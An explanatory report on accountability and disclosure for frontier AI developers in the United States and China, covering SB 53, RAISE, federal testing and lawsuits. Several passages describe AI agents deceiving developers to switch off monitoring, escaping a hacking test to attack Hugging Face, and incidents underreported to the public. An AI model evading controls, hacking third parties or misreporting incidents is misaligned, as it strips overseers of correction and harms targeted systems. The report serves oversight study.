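# Transparency and democratic oversight of AI development in the United States and China

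## What do transparency and democratic oversight of AI development mean?

Transparency in AI development is the degree to which people outside a company can find out how it builds, tests and uses its AI systems. Democratic oversight also requires that people accountable to the public have the power to question the company, judge what it did and make it change course. Both ideas matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build these models. US state laws on the subject identify them by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

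A company can disclose information about a frontier model by publishing it, which is public transparency, or by giving it to a government body that may keep it confidential, which is regulator-facing disclosure. A state can therefore know a good deal about its AI companies while its citizens know very little.

### What accountability requires

Much current writing on accountable AI starts from a definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* by Mark Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union officials were accountable to anyone, but found that people used the word for almost any virtue in government. He narrowed it to a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament,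 a court, an audit office or a single journalist.

Bovens deliberately chose the loose word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen often have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress for people. Consequences can include fines, vetoes, forced resignations and ruined reputations. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Some scholars consider reporting and debate enough for accountability, but Bovens holds that unless consequences are possible, a person is only supplying information.

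*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, applies this definition to AI, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reduces it to a forum's ability to request information, discuss it and impose sanctions. The definition fits AI developers imperfectly, because Bovens had in mind public officials, whose power voters had delegated to them through parliaments and ministers, and no voter delegated power to OpenAI or Alibaba. But he also allowed for forums that have delegated nothing to the actor, such as courts, and most of the bodies that could hold an AI developer to account are of this kind.

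Publishing information does not create such a relationship. A company can post a long safety report that nobody with authority over the company has to read, which is why Bovens treated transparency as only a precondition of accountability. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, argued that publicity works through shame, so it may not affect those who feel none. He thought it more useful to ask which kinds of transparency produce which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, set out ten limits of transparency for algorithms, several of which apply to AI companies with little adjustment. Disclosure leaves individuals to find, interpret and compare the information. A firm can hide important information among trivial details. And seeing a system's inner workings may reveal little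 about what it does in use.

One reply is that customers already serve as the missing forum. Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, who argue for "permissionless innovation", would let developers deploy systems without prior approval and rely on a looser form of accountability, in which dissatisfied users go elsewhere. *Can AI be Accountable?* calls this "an extremely forgiving system". That seems fair, because customers have no power to demand documents beyond their choice to refuse a bad product, and someone harmed by another person's use of a model may never have been a customer.

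Public consultation also falls short of accountability. Both governments publish draft rules for comment, but Bovens would class this as participation because it feeds opinions into a decision beforehand and gives commenters no power to judge the decision-maker afterwards. Officials who expect to be judged may behave better in advance, but accountability mostly comes after the fact, which is a serious weakness when nobody can undo the harm. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, therefore want someone outside the company to have the authority to stop a dangerous decision. They write that independent evaluators can currently look and warn but cannot stop such a decision. They also hold that a written record of who decided what provides only answerability unless the explanation can lead to correction or sanction.

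Democratic oversight is accountability in which the forum, the body that receives the account, itself answers to the public through elections, courts, open debate or similar means. Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Each reports back to whoever granted the power, and voters pass judgement at elections. Even a strict and competent regulator falls outside this definition if nobody beyond the state can call it to account.

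### The five-part test

Five questions follow, which one can put to any law, agency or company practice in either country.

1. Publicity: is the information public?
2. Answers: must the developer answer questions about it?
3. Verification: can an independent party check the answers?
4. Consequences: can someone impose consequences, up to and including a halt?
5. Public control: does that someone answer to the public?

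Verification is not a separate element in Bovens's list. It should be one here because developers run many of the tests on their own models, and a forum that has only the developer's account may not learn whether it is true, even after long questioning. Publicity is not strictly necessary for accountability, since a regulator can examine and fine a company in private. But if the case is kept secret, voters cannot judge how the regulator handled it.

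Bovens accepted that an obligation to answer questions can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Much government testing of American models relies on voluntary arrangements. These provide some accountability, but a company that can withdraw at will is under a weaker obligation than one that cannot.

### The stages at which outsiders can look

A frontier model passes through training, internal use, release and use after release. The stages overlap because companies often keep training models that are already in use.

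Training is the stage of AI development that outsiders see least. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, recalled that until about a year earlier governments had no warning that a company was training a powerful new model, and first heard of it when the company announced it. He listed what a company could share beforehand, including the expected dates, the amount of computation, a description of the data, the location of the computing cluster, the capabilities it expected and the names of the outside testers. Computation, duration and quantity of data should roughly match the capability that the company predicts, so a regulator could ask about any mismatch. A company that had named its testers in advance would also have to explain itself if it then gave them too little time. One objection to sharing this information is that a competitor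 could infer costs and release dates, and another is that detailed security information could help an attacker. Belfield would send the most sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government.

Internal use begins when a company puts a model to work for its own staff and nobody else. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that this use is hard to see because it escapes the scrutiny that follows a release, when users complain about a model, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Yet an internal model may run with fewer safeguards than the public version. Companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, in their own research, and they may let an internal system read private code or launch training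 runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observed that it is unclear from outside whether companies test such systems as thoroughly as released ones, and acknowledged that its own account was partly speculative because it lacked information.

Some older industries face closer government oversight than AI development does. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. What happens inside AI companies before release is becoming more important, because developers use their best models to build the next ones, and choices that no outsider saw then shape what the public eventually receives. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on the capabilities of internal models, how staff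 use them, the safety measures around them and who governs their use.

Release is easier to observe. Developers usually publish a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and outsiders can then try the product. They can examine open-weight models most closely, because anyone can download the trained parameters and test them on their own machines. But neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the downloaded copies, so outsiders get this access only after the release can no longer be reversed.

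### The developers

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, xAI and Microsoft. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and Xiaomi, several of which release open-weight models. All are commercial firms, and their staff have much of the knowledge an overseer would need.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on AI safety talks between the United States and China, finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The officials who know most about testing frontier models often lack power over the developers, while those who have that power often lack the specialised skill.

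### Who governs in the United States

Americans choose a President every four years, through electors whom each state appoints. The President directs the federal agencies and can issue executive orders, but only under powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. An order can take effect sooner than a statute, but it can do less. The June 2026 order on frontier models, for instance, lets developers choose whether to take part in government testing.

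Congress writes federal law, sets agency budgets and can compel witnesses to testify. Voters elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years.

Several federal agencies have a role in AI oversight. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers but has no control over whether they are released. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department contribute expertise in cyber operations and nuclear risks. Asia Society found no single institution clearly responsible for both evaluating models and deciding whether to release them.

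US states have their own legislatures, governors and attorneys general, and voters elect the legislators and governors directly. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption.

Courts decide whether a company has broken the law and whether a law or order is valid. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. The President appoints federal judges for life, with the Senate's consent, so voters have little influence over them. Bovens noted that judicial review can look admirable as a check on power but doubtful as a means of popular control.

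### Who governs in China

The Chinese Communist Party has authority over the state. Its leader, Xi Jinping, and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee set the broad direction of policy, and party commissions coordinate the ministries beneath them. The important commissions for AI are the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the Central Science and Technology Commission.

The State Council, headed by the premier, is China's cabinet. It issues regulations and supervises the ministries within the policies that the party leadership sets.

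The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services offered to the public. Providers go through a filing procedure that includes a security assessment before the CAC adds them to a public list. Asia Society notes that Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. He therefore helps both regulate AI and control what people may say online.

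Other ministries are responsible for other parts of AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and the Ministry of Commerce administers export controls. None of them has both the expertise to assess frontier risks and authority over the whole field.

Under China's constitution, the National People's Congress is the highest organ of state power. Its nearly 3,000 deputies usually meet in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes many laws in between. Chinese courts apply those laws but cannot strike them down, and they also work under party leadership.

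### Elections in the two systems

An election is competitive when rival parties can stand and voters can remove the people in power. Rival parties then have a motive to find and publicise the government's failures, which may matter as much for AI as the vote itself. But voting is an imprecise way to influence AI policy. Americans voting for Congress must also weigh taxes, health care and war, and those who care about frontier models may find no candidate who shares their concern.

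Chinese citizens can vote directly for village and neighbourhood committees, and for deputies to the lowest people's congresses, such as those of townships, counties and city districts. Those congresses choose the ones above them, and so on up to the National People's Congress. Eight smaller parties are legal, but they accept the Communist Party's leadership and do not compete with it for power. The government calls its system "whole-process people's democracy" and points to its consultation of citizens between elections. This consultation may well change a rule, but it gives citizens no way to dismiss the party leaders who make the final decisions.

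### One test result, five questions

Suppose a developer tests a model that only its own staff use so far, and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks. The developer reports the result in confidence to a regulator, and nobody else sees it.

The arrangement fails on publicity. It passes on answers if the regulator has a legal right to ask follow-up questions, and fails if the company may decline to answer them. Whether it passes on verification depends on what the regulator received. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found that California's law required confidential risk summaries but not the underlying test data, and contained no mechanism for independent verification. A regulator in that position would be judging the developer's description of its own test. The arrangement carries consequences only if the regulator can fine the company or order it to stop using the model.

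If the regulator is an American state agency, its head probably answers to a governor whom voters can remove, and elected legislators can summon that official to a hearing. This gives the public formal control, but that control will have little effect while the result stays secret, because neither voters nor legislators know there is anything to ask about. It may take a leak or a lawsuit for them to find out.

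If the CAC had the same report, it might be able to impose stronger consequences than the American agency, since it can refuse to list the developer's next public service. If it chose to do nothing, its superiors in the party could overrule it, but Chinese voters could not replace those superiors.

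## What must American developers disclose under state law?

State law imposes the main legal duties on American companies to disclose how they build and test frontier models. The most important such law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a plan for managing severe risks and a report on each new model, and they must tell a state office in confidence about internal use and serious incidents. SB 53 does not give officials the power to approve a model before release or to halt one.

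California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to supervise developers. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The committee called SB 53 "light-touch" because it relies on transparency for both safety and accountability.

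### Which developers SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by further training a model that began below it. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither definition is limited to companies based in California or the United States.

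Only large developers have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model and notify the state of incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they fail to, because its penalty clause covers only large developers.

A threshold based on computation may quickly become outdated. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition by regulation, but under the final text only the legislature can change it.

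### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties depend on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. The first is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the second is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

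- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm, and any fall in share prices.

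A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their unauthorised modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

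Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered serious harm. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt. The July 2025 draft was broader, counting any unauthorised access to the weights and any loss of control that damaged property. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this narrowing among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

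### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased weights;
- the response to critical safety incidents;
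- the risk that a model in internal use will get round the company's oversight.

The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a change can be in force for up to a month before the public learns of it.

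Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic product information, including the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report. Most leading companies already published system cards and frameworks, so the main effect of SB 53 is to require them to continue.

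Under the Act, a model is released once third parties can use it for anything other than developing or evaluating it. A developer can therefore use a model internally for any length of time without publishing a report on it.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. It does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

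### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of "another reasonable schedule." Kwon and Casper criticize California for not requiring the underlying test data, and their criticism applies to these summaries. The July draft would have made developers publish the full assessments.

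A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers.

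The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through the California Public Records Act. The legislature said it exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. No matching provision covers the internal-use summaries, which only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see.

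| Document | Who can read it | What may be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, and any material change to it | Anyone | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law |
| Transparency report at release | Anyone | The same |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Cal OES staff who need to know | Confidential in full |
| Critical safety incident report | Cal OES, and other public bodies if it or the Attorney General shares the report | Exempt from public-records requests |
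| Annual summary of incidents | The Legislature and the Governor | Anonymised, without trade secrets or sensitive security details |

A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Nobody has to approve the redaction beforehand, but an investigator could ask for the unredacted version during those five years.

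The first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027. On 21 August 2026, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page contained only background and a link to the reporting portal. The July proposal would have had the Attorney General publish the summary, but the final text only requires Cal OES to send it to the Legislature and the Governor, although reports of this kind normally become public. Because so few companies cross the threshold, Cal OES may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

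The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to a maximum of $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in the final weeks. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

### What other state laws and bills add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, so a company that complies with SB 53 will already meet much of what New York requires. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers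 and report annually. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office may matter more than the shorter deadline, because SB 53 sends reports to an emergency-services agency with many other responsibilities.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The July draft of California's SB 53, as amended in committee, would also have required a yearly outside audit, to check whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The committee delayed that requirement until 2030 to give the small AI-auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then removed it, so California's law does not require these audits.

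Two California measures deal with AI auditors. AB 1405 would create a state register of auditors, through which people could also report an auditor's misconduct. It would help regulators identify auditors but would not require developers to hire one. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that government licenses to examine developers' safety practices. As introduced in 2025, it encouraged developers to volunteer for certification by letting them use it as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That might have led to more outside checking, but it might also have made it harder for injured people to have their cases heard. CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, in early October 2026, that Newsom had recently signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, but it did not name them,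 so they may or may not be these two.

California's AB 2013 requires disclosures about training data, which SB 53 does not. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a summary of the data they used, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. They do not have to release the data itself. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 (CalMatters, 2025) and has no computing threshold, so it applies to many more companies than SB 53.

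xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in late December 2025 to block AB 2013. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that its datasets were trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that forcing it to reveal them was unconstitutional. The case has since gone to appeal, where the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly power, joined a brief defending the law. It argues that even basic disclosures can expose copyright problems, bias and market concentration. A ruling for xAI could weaken other disclosure laws too, though SB 53 is less exposed because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

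Federal law could displace all of these laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to it. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

### A model in internal use for four months

Suppose a large developer starts using a new model internally on 1 February 2027 and releases it on 1 June. The developer follows the default three-month schedule, counted from the first day of internal use.

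| Date | What the developer must do | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February | Have its safety framework on its website | Anyone |
| 1 February | Nothing: internal use requires no notice | Nobody outside the company |
| By 1 May | Send a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | Cal OES, in confidence |
| By 1 June | Publish the transparency report and, under AB 2013, the training-data documentation | Anyone |

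Suppose that on 10 March the company discovers that the model has deceived engineers in order to switch off a monitoring tool, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must report this to California by 25 March. If the event also qualified under New York's law, the 72-hour deadline there would fall on about 13 March. The public may not learn of the event even in June, because transparency reports do not have to include earlier incidents. The annual summary due to the Legislature in January 2028 should reflect the event in some form, without naming the company.

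The developer could also have told Cal OES that it would report every six months, in which case the model could be on sale for two months before the first internal-use summary arrived. The Act requires the schedule to be reasonable but gives the office no explicit power to reject it.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's defence depended on the framework's wording and on whether the model was autonomous enough to need those safeguards. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked that autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors,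 read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Fortune, 2026). The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The allegation remains unproven, but outsiders could make it because the framework was public.

California's biggest case against a frontier developer began with the July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

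California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. He wants court orders that would force the company to change its practices, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for. He also seeks restitution, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but a court may count a great many violations when a company has misled many people.

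The complaint also shows how little the state may know without an investigation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report on the complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had engaged constructively with the Attorney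 General, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major lab faces. No court has yet ruled on either account.

OpenAI may not have had to report most of those incidents under SB 53. When an agent escapes a test and enters another company's computers, that counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic or the deception clause applies. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. The agents got past controls during a test of their hacking ability, and lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. If OpenAI did file a report, the public would have no right to see it.

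Other states have used general legal powers. Pennsylvania's Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from the company. Florida's Attorney General asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* in Tom's Hardware. If he succeeds, the court would impose outside supervision that neither California's legislature nor Congress has required.

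### Developers write their own standards

SB 53 specifies which subjects developers must cover but not how safe a model must be. A company could set its danger threshold high, promise modest safeguards and still comply fully. Speaking to Fortune, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He meant to embarrass OpenAI by stressing how easy he thought the law was to obey, but his description is also a serious criticism of the law.

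The main reply is that a company can no longer break a published promise without legal risk. The July draft of SB 53 required developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol. The final text added the words "comply with", and a large developer that departs from its own framework now faces a penalty. Bonta's claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading shows that older law already offered some protection. But under SB 53 the state can seek a penalty for the broken commitment without having to show that anyone was misled.

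There is also a reasonable case for letting developers set the standards for now, because tests for dangerous capabilities change quickly and a threshold written into statute could soon be too strict or too lax. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought regulation had to keep pace with the technology.

But making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who expects the Attorney General to read the framework will prefer flexible wording, and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a lot can depend on a single condition. A company can also weaken a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Customers, employees and journalists may object, but the Act does not let the state reject a justification because it is poor. Audits would make broken promises easier to detect, but they would not strengthen a weak framework if auditors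 checked the company only against that framework.

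## What can the US federal government see, require and stop?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute required an American company to publish a safety plan for a frontier model, report an incident involving one, or submit one for testing. Any such duties come from state law. Federal agencies mostly see what developers agree to show them. Since 2025, Congress has debated whether to override the state laws and what to replace them with.

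### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examines what frontier models can do and how they could affect national security, ideally before release. It already had agreements to do this with Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Meta is the only large American developer not on that list.

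These agreements do not oblige a company to change or delay a model, whatever CAISI finds. CAISI publishes some of its results, but no law requires it to, and the public often depends on what the developer puts in its system card. In late 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published reports on unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, which it could download without asking the company.

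In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered stronger oversight, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June provides only for voluntary evaluation of models' cyber abilities, and the evaluation is classified, so voters cannot find out how a model performed.

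The government did use a binding power on 12 June, when, according to CSIS, it issued an export-control directive that blocked anyone who is not a US citizen from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. The government can therefore restrict a finished model quickly if it treats access as an export. But export controls govern who may receive a technology and do not require the developer to explain how it tested the model. The directive also left US citizens free to use both models.

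### The accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the Federal Trade Commission

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, and the public has no right under the accord to read the auditor's findings. The accord could still matter indirectly, because a company that advertises safeguards it lacks may face a claim for deceiving the public, as OpenAI now does in California.

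Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Congress has not given the Force any authority over developers, so any order to a company would have to rely on powers that an agency already has. Much of the Force's work may stay secret because an intelligence chief leads it.

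The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has stronger powers. It can compel companies to hand over documents and can sue those that mislead consumers. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission normally investigates in private, so the public may learn little unless the inquiry ends in a lawsuit, a settlement or a published study. Its powers are also better suited to dealing with broken promises than with dangerous models, because a company that had promised nothing about a risk would be harder to accuse of deception.

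### The dispute over state laws

The AI industry has pressed Congress to preempt state AI laws. The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium in the budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. A second attempt, through the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

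The President then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected that a President has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To get rid of one, the administration has to persuade a court, Congress or the state itself.

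States have sometimes given way to federal pressure. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. The White House sent the leader of the state senate a letter, which had no legal force, saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

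In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. No court has yet ruled on the FTC's theory.

The third attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws offered federal duties in exchange. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire auditors. The draft would also have written CAISI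 into law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that software trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to its preemption clause. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause to fight state laws in court. Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft so that fewer committees would have to consider each piece. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER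 Act.

### What developers would disclose under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It uses the same computing threshold as California and borrows much of California's language. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) then divides developers by money over the previous three years:

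- a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
- a "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

California's heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company that spends billions on training but has less revenue than that could be exempt from them and still count as large under the federal bill.

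Under the bill, a large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, as under California's SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days. That could fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets developers decide how demanding their plans are. How much it helped would depend on the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The bill does not mention Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

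Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a new or substantially modified model. The ban on false statements is weaker than California's because it covers only statements in these reports that the developer knows are false.

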